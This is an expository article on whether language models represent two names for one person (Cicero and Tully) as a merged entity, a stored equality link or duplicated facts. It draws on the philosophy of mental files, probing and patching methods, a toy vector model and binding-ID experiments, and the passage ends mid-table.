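# Merged entities or stored equality facts: how probes and interventions can tell them apart in language models

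## Two ways a language model could treat two names as one entity

Many older English books call the Roman statesman and orator Marcus Tullius Cicero "Tully". A reader who knows this will answer a question about Tully from what they know about Cicero. A large language model may also give the same answers for both names, but the answers alone do not show how it produces them. The model may have one internal representation of the man, which both names activate. Or it may have two, one for Cicero and one for Tully, along with a learned fact that Cicero and Tully are the same person. Interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside trained networks, could in principle tell these two arrangements apart.

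Philosophers have long asked the same thing about people. In 1892 Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star is the evening star" can teach somebody something, while "the morning star is the morning star" cannot, although both expressions stand for Venus. Recanati's *Mental Files and Identity* opens with a similar example, "Cicero is Tully". Frege's answer was that each name has both a bearer and a sense, which is a way of presenting that bearer. This explains how a rational person can accept that Cicero was a philosopher and deny that Tully was, but not what changes in the person's head when they learn that Cicero is Tully.

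### Dots, files and equals signs

P. F. Strawson illustrated that change in *Subject and Predicate in Logic and Grammar* (1974), which Goodman (2024) quotes at length in *Mental Files*. He pictured a person's knowledge as something like a railway map. Each individual the person knows of is a dot with its names written beside it, and each line from a dot bears a predicate. "Caesar was bald" is a line with a free end, while "Caesar loved Brutus" is a line to another dot. Most new information adds a line, but someone who learns that Cicero is Tully removes one of two dots and moves its lines and names to the other. Strawson also described the change using file cards, with one new card bearing both names replacing two old ones.

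Recanati also uses mental files but denies that accepting an identity generally merges them. On his account, accepting "Cicero is Tully" links two files and lets information flow between them. If one contains "is bald" and the other "is well-read", the thinker can conclude that some bald man is well-read, while both files remain. One reason to keep both is that people accept identities they are not certain of, and a link is easy to undo. Another is that files reflect different ways of being in touch with a thing. Someone who recognises the man cutting his grass as Noam Chomsky has one file based on what he sees and an older file about Chomsky, and has no reason to discard either.

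The disagreement is narrower for proper names than it seems. Recanati accepts Strawson's rule of one file per object for "encyclopedia entries", which are long-lived files that collect information about a thing however it arrives. Strawson was writing about proper names, and what a model trained on text holds about Cicero looks more like an encyclopedia entry than like a brief glimpse of someone. So the philosophy describes both links and mergers well, but gives little reason to expect links rather than mergers in a language model.

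The two accounts may be equivalent. In *Images of Identity*, Millikan compares Strawson's model, in which two mental words merge, with an "equals sign" model, in which they stay separate and a mark joins them. Millikan concludes that the models amount to the same thing, because the mark, like the merger, lets the thinker use either word wherever the other would do. If the equals sign always works, as this argument assumes, no list of ordinary questions about Cicero will separate the accounts. A link that works in only one direction, or fails for some kinds of question, would produce differences in behaviour. In a footnote, Millikan also allows for a system that records its identity judgments so that it can reverse them, but finds it implausible as psychology.

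If a thinker needed the stored premise "Cicero = Cicero" before combining two beliefs about Cicero, the thinker would also need further premises to tie the name in that premise to the name in the beliefs, and so on without end. Goodman and Recanati both conclude that some sameness has to be built into the way a mind stores its beliefs. The same is true of language models. A stored equality between "Cicero" and "Tully" presupposes that different occurrences of "Cicero" in text already lead to the same representation, so the open question is only how the model handles the second name, "Tully".

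Experiments suggest that people can form either structure. Anderson's *The Processing of Referring Expressions within a Semantic Network* describes one in which subjects learned facts such as "the smart Russian cursed the salesgirl" and "the tall lawyer caused the accident". Either before or after these facts, they also learned that the smart Russian was the tall lawyer. Anderson then timed how long they took to verify sentences they had studied and sentences they had to infer from the identity. When they learned the identity first, the times were close, at 2,310 milliseconds for studied sentences and 2,388 for inferred ones. When they learned it last, studied sentences took 1,978 milliseconds and inferred ones 2,634. Anderson explains this by proposing that people form a single memory node in the first case and two nodes joined by an "=" link in the second, where inference requires an extra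 step.

The gap closed over four blocks of trials. Anderson attributed this to subjects copying facts from one node to the other, which gradually made the linked nodes behave like a merged one. The fuller report, *Memory for information about individuals* (Anderson, 1977), makes a more limited claim about the single node. It says that subjects integrated the facts only when the experimenters worked hard to encourage a unitary impression of the person.

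The copying matters because it suggests a third arrangement, duplicated facts, in which two representations each hold the same facts. A language model could end up with duplicated facts without any link between the two representations, because its training text gave the same facts under both names. Someone who only asks the model questions can mistake this arrangement for either of the others.

### The same pictures in a transformer

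Anderson had only response times and errors as evidence. Researchers can read and change every number inside a language model, but knowing which ones to examine requires some familiarity with the transformer, the architecture of the models discussed here.

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers refines it. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. The running state at one position is the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (2026) describes as a sum to which every block of the network writes. Leaving out some details, for position i and layer l:

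h(i, l+1) = h(i, l) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a is the contribution of attention, which in these models carries information to each position from the residual streams of earlier positions. The term m is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A name can span several tokens, and only the last of them can receive information from all the others, so it is a natural place to look for a representation of the entity named.

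Strawson's dot has no exact counterpart in a transformer. A file persists, but a transformer keeps its long-term knowledge in its weights, the numbers learned in training, and its activations exist only while it processes a particular text. Clarke (2022) argues in *Mental Filing Systems* that a file is whatever ties predicates together in a mind so that the thinker treats them as true of one thing, and leaves open what it is made of. Under that definition, the idea applies well enough to transformers.

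A merged representation is a pattern of activation that both names produce by some layer, and that later layers use to retrieve facts whichever name the text used. The whole vectors need not match, because the model still has to keep track of the name, if only to keep spelling it the same way, just as Strawson's new card bears both names. Stored equality means two patterns, each with its own facts, and a learned association that leads from one to the other.

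The distinction between the two accounts is less sharp than it sounds. A model has to process any name before it can retrieve facts about the name's bearer, so in a sense it always converts "Tully" into something else. The accounts differ over whether the model has a separate representation of Tully, with its own facts, before the conversion.

It also matters whether the equality comes from the prompt or from training. A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, may state it: "Tully is another name for Cicero. Cicero lives in the red house. Where does Tully live?" Ordinarily the weights do not change while a model reads a prompt, so reading one cannot remove a dot from long-term memory. The model may build a shared pattern that lasts only as long as the text does, or it may keep two patterns and use attention to get from one to the other when it reaches the question. Training rewrites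 the weights, and could leave either a lasting merger or a lasting link. Anderson assumed that human memory cannot erase anything, so subjects who learned the identity late had to add a link, but this restriction does not apply to training a network. A finding about equalities in prompts therefore may not hold for equalities learned in training.

### Three things called binding

Much of the relevant research uses the term "binding". In neuroscience, the binding problem is how a brain represents that a colour, a shape and a movement belong to one object when different areas process them. In work on language models, the term refers to several functions that are easy to confuse.

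Given the prompt "Anna has the key and Ben has the map," a model has to tie the key to Anna and the map to Ben, though its weights hold nothing about either of them. This is called binding an attribute to an entity, which is a person or thing the text is about. There is evidence that some models do this with abstract tags called binding IDs. If the text continues "she opened the door," the model also has to tie "she" to Anna, as it would a second name for her. Linguists call the relation between two mentions of one entity coreference. For coreference, binding means connecting a pronoun or new name to someone already in the prompt.

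Binding "Cicero" to Arpinum and the consulship is different because the prompt may not contain those facts. The model then has to use the name to retrieve them from its weights. In Recanati's terms, the Anna described in the prompt resembles a temporary file, and the Cicero stored in the weights resembles an encyclopedia entry. Working out that "Tully" in a text refers to the famous orator is then a kind of recognition, which Recanati treats as linking a temporary file to a lasting one.

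The puzzle about Cicero and Tully mostly concerns this last kind of binding. Experiments on invented people in short prompts are relevant to it by analogy. They can show which mechanisms a transformer can build, but not that it uses the same mechanism for a well-known person like Cicero.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, from an activation h and predicts yes if the result is positive. Researchers could train such a probe on activations at the last token of many names to predict whether each person named was Roman. A pair probe takes the activations for two mentions, such as "Cicero" in one sentence and "the orator" in the next, and predicts whether they refer to the same entity.

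In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations and measures the effect on its output. *MURANO* (2026) defines activation patching as taking an activation from a run on one input and inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another. For example, replacing the activation for "Tully" with the one for "Caesar" in "Tully was born in" might change the answer from Arpinum to Rome. In ablation, the researcher removes something, such as the direction a probe uses to distinguish Romans from Greeks, and checks whether the model still classifies Cicero as a Roman. A subspace intervention changes only a small set of directions in the activation vector. A researcher could use it to swap only the part that seems to identify the person, and check whether the facts change while the spelling of the name stays the same.

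Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of unit length, so that P = UUᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes that part from an activation h with h′ = h − αPh, where α = 1 removes it completely. Replacing it with the same part of an activation h* from another run gives h′ = h − Ph + Ph*. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) bring patching, ablation and several other methods under one theory. They call this kind of swap an interchange intervention, or a distributed interchange intervention when the quantity of interest is spread over many neurons.

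A successful probe shows that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Millikan made the same distinction for brains. Neurons that respond to one object may fire in synchrony, but this shows only that the brain contains information about sameness, as dark clouds contain information about rain. For Millikan, a mark of sameness is something the system uses to put facts together.

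In many cases, a probe can recover information from a language model that has little effect on the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a linear probe, trained on trials where the model answered wrongly, that recovered the right answer from the final layer with 0.739 accuracy, or 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features and ablated them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

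Relations between concepts, which are closer to the case of two names, behave similarly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded a concept's parent category in four models, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions involved often had only a weak effect on the model's predicted words.

A pair probe may also memorise the pairing of Cicero and Tully if its training examples include them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations don't contain the information it is meant to detect.

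Patching avoids that problem, but it can locate a place that influences the answer without revealing what that place carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. At the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes found little trace of the count. If patching the activation at "Tully" changes the birthplace that the model gives, the activation may have held one representation that both names share, or a separate representation of Tully that the model still had to link to Cicero.

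## What each account predicts, with a worked example

Theorem-proving programs also have to handle two names for one thing, and we can read how they do it in their code. *Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes a prover that groups equal terms into classes and picks one member of each class to represent it. If the prover has a = b and b = c, it may pick a. When it later derives that c is a natural number, it stores only that a is a natural number, along with the equalities it used to replace c with a. This corresponds to a merged representation, because a fact about c and the same fact about a are now one entry, and nothing has to be transferred between them.

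A program could instead use stored equality, keeping "Cicero = Tully" as a separate statement and following it to Cicero's facts whenever a question about Tully arrives. Or it could store duplicated facts by applying a substitution rule to everything at once and writing out each fact again with the other name. Sergeev rejected such a rule because the copies multiply. Ten facts about a man with three names become thirty, and one fact relating two such men becomes nine. Once the copies exist, the program would still answer every old question correctly if somebody deleted the equality.

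*egg* (2020) presents a software library for this kind of rewriting and gives a criterion for merging. A function called find returns the representative of a term's class, and two terms are equal exactly when find returns the same representative for both. In a language model, the counterpart of find would be whatever layers turn the tokens of a name into a pattern for the person. Nobody programmed those layers, so researchers have to infer from activations and answers whether they produce the same pattern for "Cicero" and "Tully".

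### A toy model

This model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose every activation is a sum of mutually perpendicular vectors of length one. The vectors c and t represent the spellings "Cicero" and "Tully", and i, i1 and i2 represent persons. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two activations are, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

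With a merged representation, both names lead to one person direction:

Cicero = 3i + c  
Tully = 3i + t

The dot product is 9 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.90, which is below 1 only because the spellings differ.

With stored equality, the names start out as 3i1 + c and 3i2 + t, and their similarity is 0. A later layer then applies the learned association by adding 2i2 to Cicero and 2i1 to Tully:

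Cicero = 3i1 + 2i2 + c  
Tully = 2i1 + 3i2 + t

Now the similarity is 12/14 = 0.86. If the association runs only from Cicero to Tully, Tully's vector stays at 3i2 + t and the similarity is 6/√140 = 0.51.

With duplicated facts, no layer connects i1 and i2, but the model retrieves the same five attributes for both names, such as "orator" and "born in Arpinum". If each attribute adds 2 along its own direction, the similarity is 20/30 = 0.67. High similarity in a late layer therefore doesn't show which arrangement the model uses, because all three produce fairly high similarity.

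Similarities are harder to interpret in real models, whose activations tend to share a large common component. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report average similarities between random activations of 0.86 to 0.99 in six representative models. The baseline also varies a lot between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average similarity across different prompts of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model. Adding a common component of 5m to every vector in the toy model raises the merged pair to 34/35 = 0.97 and the unlinked pair from 0 to 25/35 = 0.71. To interpret a raw similarity of 0.71 between "Cicero" and "Tully", a researcher would need to compare it with the figure for unrelated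 people, or subtract the average activation before computing the similarity.

Suppose the model is next trained on an invented fact under one name only, that Tully owned a grey mule. Assume that training attaches the fact to Tully's person direction, and that later layers retrieve it with a strength equal to an activation's component along that direction. With a merged representation, the retrieval strength is 3 for both names. With stored equality, it is 3 for Tully. For Cicero, it is 2 if the model looks up the fact after the link has acted, and 0 if it does so before. With duplicated facts, the strength for Cicero is 0.

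Removing the link means subtracting whatever it added. Under stored equality, the similarity returns to 0, and Cicero's reading for the mule drops from 2 to 0, while Tully's stays at 3. The other two arrangements have no link, so their numbers do not change.

| | Merged representation | Stored equality | Duplicated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in an early layer | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in a late layer | 0.90 | 0.86, or 0.51 if one-way | 0.67 |
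| New fact about Tully, read under Tully | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New fact about Tully, read under Cicero | 3 | 2 after the link, 0 before | 0 |
| The same reading with the link removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Late similarity with the link removed | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 |

The zeros for duplicated facts assume that training attaches the mule fact to the person direction alone, but nothing in gradient descent particularly favors that. If training attached the fact to Tully's whole late activation, it would read out for Cicero at 0.67 of its strength for Tully, merely because the two share attributes. It would also read out at 0.40 for another orator with three of the five attributes. An experiment on transfer therefore needs similar people as controls, to check that the fact has reached Cicero in particular.

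### Tests for a real model

**Transfer of new facts** is the test with the closest existing experiments, although they concern languages and not names. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two copies of English. The copies had the same structure and split words in the same way, but used separate sets of tokens, so that "orator" in one copy had no token in common with "orator" in the other. The researchers added 2,048 invented facts, varied how often each appeared in each copy, and fitted

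accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

Their score is 100 × β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other copy helps as much as reading it in the copy that the question uses. The toy model would score 100% if merged and 67% with a two-way link that acts in time. The real models scored −2.6% with 360 million parameters and −1.5% with 7 billion, which is effectively no transfer. The two sets of token embeddings had similar overall structure, but the embeddings of matching tokens did not correspond. Duplicated facts without a link would produce these results.

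The benefit of partial sharing was not proportional to the amount shared. When Gaber and colleagues tied together 20% of each matching pair of embeddings, the score was 8.6%, and at 50% it was 82.7%. Moderate similarity between two names may therefore be a poor predictor of how well facts transfer between them. However, "Cicero" and "Tully" have a large advantage over the two Englishes because the same words surround both names.

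In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on synthetic facts about births and deaths in two artificial languages. Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language used to teach it those facts, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. It was high only in models that had formed unified representations early in training. Models were more likely to form separate representations when the language was easy to recognise and helped to predict the answer. If names work similarly, an alias from one kind of text, such as "Tully" from older books, is more likely than a spelling variant to get its own representation.

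**Removal of the link** separates the accounts more sharply than the table suggests, because a merged model also has a step that can be cut, from the name "Tully" to the shared person direction. Cutting that step leaves only t, so the model loses every fact under the name "Tully", including the one about the mule. Under stored equality, cutting the link removes only the facts that Tully got through Cicero. The experimenter should therefore check both Cicero's old facts and facts taught under Tully. In practice, it is hard to find the link and remove it without damaging anything else.

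**Symmetry** helps distinguish the two accounts because a merged representation shares facts equally between both names, whereas a model can learn an association in only one direction. In the toy model with the one-way link, querying Cicero retrieves facts taught under Tully with strength 2, but querying Tully retrieves facts taught under Cicero with strength 0.

Real models answer more accurately under some names than others. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models the same question using the title of an entity's Wikipedia article and using another name that redirects there. Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but that of Jack Back, his pseudonym, as actor. In a preliminary test of that model on 14,489 pairs, it was right only under the article title in 2,821 cases and only under the other name in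 608. One-way links might explain this asymmetry, but so would a merged representation that rare names activate weakly. If Tully were i + t and Cicero 3i + c, the model would read every fact a third as strongly under Tully as under Cicero, and might fail on the harder ones. The two names' similarity would be 0.67, the same as with duplicated facts. If a model were taught a fact under Cicero and learned it well, but showed no trace of it under Tully, that would be better evidence for a one-way link.

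A model may also see an equality many times without learning to use it. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lines of logic of the form a=b, where both sides had the same truth value. They trained a probe to judge whether two new expressions were equal, and it scored 50.5%, about chance. Adding the reversed lines, b=a, did not help (50.3%). Adding the trivial lines a=a and b=b raised accuracy to 92.7%, and adding both kinds raised it to 98.8%. The experiment used logical expressions, not names, but it gives reason to doubt that repeating "Tully is Cicero" in training text guarantees a link in either direction.

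**The depth at which similarity appears** is the easiest thing to measure. A merged pair should become similar about as soon as the model has processed the last token of each name. A linked pair should pass through a stage with two distinct person patterns, and a pair with duplicated facts should become similar only as the model retrieves their attributes. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) finds that information about entities forms low-dimensional subspaces in early layers, so the stage with two distinct patterns could be brief and easy to miss.

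**Longer chains of facts** should be harder for a model with stored equality. Finding the province of Cicero's birthplace takes two lookups. Finding the province of Tully's birthplace takes three, because the model must first look up that Tully is Cicero, and it has a fixed number of layers in which to do this. Longer chains of names should also make facts harder to retrieve. If each link passes on two thirds of the strength it receives, a fact read at 3 under its own name falls to 2 after one link and 1.33 after two. A prover that uses representatives doesn't have this problem, since all the names in a class lead directly to one term. With real names, the comparison is fair only if the model answers the simple questions equally well under both, because Tully is rarer and the model could fail for that reason alone.

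**Sentences about someone who does not know the identity** are difficult for a model that merges the names. Suppose Livia believes Cicero was a consul and has never heard the name Tully. A model that has replaced both names with one person may wrongly conclude that she would agree that Tully was a consul. Sergeev's prover would have the same problem if it were used to reason about beliefs. It can assume an equality temporarily within an inner scope, a part of a proof with an extra assumption, but each inner scope inherits all the equalities from outside. Livia's beliefs would need a scope that ignores the equality between Cicero and Tully.

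However, a correct answer about Livia would not refute merging, because c and t still differ and the model could use the spellings to track what she has heard. Patching is more informative. In a merged model, swapping the person part of the two activations should not change the answer about Livia, but swapping the spelling part should. If the model keeps separate persons and uses them to track her beliefs, swapping i1 and i2 should change the answer.

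### Why a pair probe fits every account

A pair probe's success does not tell the accounts apart, because they all predict that the activations contain something that correlates with identity. In the late layers of the toy model, the probe could succeed with a merged pair by comparing their components along i, with a linked pair by using what the link has added, and with duplicated facts by using the five shared attributes.

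A probe that has memorised a pairing holds the equality in its own weights. A bilinear probe, like the one Wu and colleagues used, computes a score h₁ᵀWh₂ from two activations and a learned matrix W. If W contains the single term i1i2ᵀ, then Cicero and Tully score 3 × 3 = 9 before any link has acted, even though their similarity is 0. Testing the probe on names it did not see in training prevents this. Including distinct people with nearly the same attributes, such as siblings in the same profession, makes it harder for the probe to rely on duplicated facts. A good score on such pairs in an early layer would count against duplicated facts, but an early link would explain it as well as a merger would.

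Probes can also rely on incidental features of the test sentences. Wu and colleagues tested the older models GPT-2 XL and BERT-large on pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", where one sentence can be true and the other false. They also used pairs that must have the same truth value, such as one sentence saying that a man speaks Lao and another saying that he speaks the official language of Laos. The probe separated the two types of pair with 100% accuracy, but it could do so by detecting a verb like "wants". When every sentence contained both a verb like "wants" and one like "speaks", accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 XL and 51.0% for BERT.

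Interventions come closer to settling the question because they change what the model does. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intervention that learns which directions to swap can mislead by combining a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output. In the paper's thought experiment, such an intervention makes a model appear to choose between "is" and "are" by the gender of the subject.

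The toy model has the same weakness. With duplicated facts, before the attributes arrive, Cicero is at 3i1 + c, Tully at 3i2 + t and Caesar at 3i3 plus a spelling. A learned method could choose the direction u = (i1 + i2)/√2, halfway between the two persons. Swapping the components along u and i3 from Tully into Caesar replaces 3i3 with 1.5i1 + 1.5i2. Later layers then retrieve "Arpinum" at 1.5 from each copy of the fact, for a total of 3, the same as for Tully. Swapping from Cicero gives an identical result. Both names therefore appear to set a single shared variable, although the model has two persons and no link between them.

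The fact about the mule reveals the mistake. After the swap, the model retrieves it at 1.5 whichever name was the source, but without a swap it retrieves it at 3 for Tully and 0 for Cicero. A fact the model has learned under only one name is therefore a much better test than one it may have learned under both. It also helps to test the rival explanation with the same care, because both may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or" and found that two different algorithms were both perfect causal matches for it.

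### Mixed cases

A link may act first and produce a shared state. Suppose that Tully begins as 3i2 + t, and an early layer responds to i2 by writing 3i1 and cancelling i2. From then on Tully is 3i1 + t, its similarity to Cicero is 0.90, and a fact that training attaches to i1 has a readout of 3 under both names. Every test in later layers would indicate a merger. Tully has a separate state only in the early layers, and no facts are attached to that state, so cutting the link would leave no facts to retrieve under that name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that most spellings of "Barack Obama" lead to the same top-ranked neuron in an early layer. If that neuron belongs to a shared state, any link between the spellings must act before that neuron.

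Sharing can also be partial, with some facts attached to the person and others to a name. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text mentioned each entity under any name, and how often it used the name in the question. When questions used alternative names, Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with each count even after controlling for the other, with partial correlations of 0.146 for mentions under any name and 0.064 for mentions under the name in the question. If facts learned under one name never helped with questions using another, the count across all names should add little. However, the correlations are small, and questions about well-known people could be easier for other reasons.

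Finally, a system can merge two terms and still keep a record that they are equal. *Sundance* (2026) describes a program-verification tool that puts equal terms in one class but also keeps a labelled edge for each merger, recording why the two terms were equal. When it reaches a contradiction, it follows these edges back to the assumptions responsible. Millikan thought it implausible that minds keep a reversible record like this, but such records are ordinary in engineering. A language model could likewise retrieve Cicero's facts from a merged state and separately store, as a fact about words, that "Tully" is an old name for him. Finding that stored fact would count against a merger only if removing it changed what the model retrieves for Tully. Failing to find it would not be evidence for a merger either. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names matched, it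 accepted only about a third of the true pairs, and its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance.

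## Interventions that show how a prompt's names are tied to their attributes

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models use tags called binding IDs to keep two people's attributes apart. In their main task, capitals, the model reads one sentence placing Alice in the capital of France and another placing Bob in the capital of Thailand, then answers which city Bob lives in. The model's weights store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt links Bob to Thailand.

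On their account, the activation at each name or country is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for its tag:

Alice = alice + e₀  
France = france + a₀  
Bob = bob + e₁  
Thailand = thailand + a₁

The tags e₀ and a₀ form a pair, and so do e₁ and a₁. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag pairs with Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt first tested two consequences of this. Factorizability means that a country's own token holds everything about the country that affects the answer. They took the activations for Italy from a second prompt in which it came first, and copied them over those for France at every layer. They froze the activations at later tokens so that these could not adjust to the change. As predicted, the model then answered Rome for Alice and still answered Bangkok for Bob. Replacing a name worked too. When they replaced both the first name and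 the first country, the model answered questions about the new name with the new country's capital, and guessed roughly evenly on questions about the old name.

Position independence means that the model matches tags and ignores the words' positions in the text. Researchers tested this by altering the rotary position embeddings, which give the attention mechanism each token's position. Making the two names appear to trade places barely changed the answers. Making the countries appear to trade places had a small effect, which favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

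A more direct test changes the tags and leaves the words alone. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe a tag by itself, but they could estimate the difference a₁ − a₀. They averaged the activations of second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first countries. With Alice and Bob, the test goes like this:

1. Add a₁ − a₀ to the activation for France, which becomes france + a₁.
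2. Subtract a₁ − a₀ from the activation for Thailand, which becomes thailand + a₀.
3. Ask where Bob lives. His tag, e₁, now pairs with the tag on France, so the model should answer Paris. For Alice, it should answer Bangkok.
4. Swap the tags on the two names as well, using e₁ − e₀. Alice's tag now pairs with the one on France again, so the original answers should return.

The model LLaMA-30B did almost exactly this. The table gives its accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it fits the original prompt.

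| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same swaps with random vectors | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested used such tags, and the interventions worked better in larger models. The tags also transferred between tasks. With three people in the prompt, tags estimated on the capitals task itself gave 88% accuracy, tags from prompts that listed all the names before any of the countries gave 87%, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. Guessing would give 33%.

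Mixtures of two tags also worked as tags, as long as the tags given to the two people were far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave both people nearly the same tag, accuracy fell to about 50% because the model could no longer match each person to the right country. This is a failure if the names refer to two people, but if they refer to one person, a merged representation would require a shared tag.

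They also found that a multiple-choice task works differently. The model Tulu-13B seemed to write each option's letter directly into the activations for that option's text, with no tag linking the two. A model could conceivably treat an alias the same way and write "Alice" into the activation for her second name.

### The order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt did not say what distinguishes one tag from another. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that tags differ largely by the order in which the prompt mentions things. Their prompts described seven boxes, each holding one object, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the activation for the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In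 the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction tracked whether the box came first, second, third and so on.

They then pushed the activation along this direction, using

h′ = h + αBᵀ(Bh + βv)

where B reads off the activation's coordinates in the subspace, v is one step, β is the number of steps and α scales the change. For a question about Box Z, one step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Three steps gave map again, and four, five and six gave string, watch and meat, the contents of the last three boxes. The answers sometimes repeat or skip a box because each place in the order occupies a stretch of the line and a step may not match its length. Llama-3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models showed similar effects.

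Dai and colleagues put filler phrases before the list, which moved every box later in the text without changing the order in which the boxes were mentioned. The direction correlated strongly with this order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

In another control, more relevant to the question of two names, they rewrote the prompts so that nothing related an object to a box, for example by saying that both were "scattered around". The order codes of the box and the object still matched nearly as well as before. Two things can therefore share an order code simply because each came first among things of its kind. If "Alice" and her alias shared an order code, a researcher would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that the model treats them as the same person.

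Repeating a name complicates the code. In a short 2025 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues gave one box three objects, mentioned at different points in the list. They could recover all three positions from the activation for the box's name, but needed more than 20 directions to do so. Even a single name, when repeated, does not simply carry one number, so an experiment on aliases would need a repeated name for comparison.

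### Pointers that look back

Attention compares a query vector at a later token with key vectors at earlier tokens, and brings information forward from those that match. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, explained how order codes could work within this system. They used short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. They describe four steps:

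1. Each character, container and drink gets an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
2. The token for the drink receives copies of the character's and container's IDs. These copies serve as an address, and the drink's own ID is stored beside them as a payload.
3. The question's last token receives other copies of the same character and container IDs, which serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's ID.
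4. The drink's ID then serves as a pointer in a second lookup, which brings back the word "coffee".

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the IDs were at the character and container tokens in layers 20 to 34 and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. The last token held the drink's ID in layers 34 to 52 and the drink itself after layer 56.

The best evidence comes from an intervention that made the model give an answer that was wrong for both stories used. Suppose the correct answer to the original story is coffee, the second drink mentioned. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying the last token's activation from the second story into the original after layer 56 made the model answer tea in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer beer, the first drink in the original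 story. At those layers, the activation encoded the drink's position in the order, and the model had not yet looked up which drink was there.

Swapping the IDs at the character and container tokens had no effect by itself, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. The researchers had to freeze the drink tokens to see an effect. Someone who swapped a name's tag and let the rest of the prompt recompute could wrongly conclude that the tag did nothing.

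One of their extensions resembles an alias more closely. A story may add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, and the model should then answer questions about Bob using what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives this added sentence its own ID. Later tokens attend to the sentence and retrieve what appears to be Carla's ordering ID, although the researchers could not establish exactly what it was with only two characters. The model might handle "Alice is also called Carol" in the same way, by storing the equality at that sentence in the prompt and retrieving it when a question mentions Carol.

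### Finding a fact by place, by name or by direct pointer

These studies used short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale", and found that order alone does not explain how models find the answer. It distinguishes three mechanisms. The positional mechanism looks up a group by its place in the list, such as second. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the group that contains it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's token.

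Models need the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token for "tea" can hold information about Tim, but Tim's token comes too early to hold information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first gets a pointer to Tim from elsewhere and then uses it to find his token.

With ordinary prompts, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts for which they disagree:

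| Place | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
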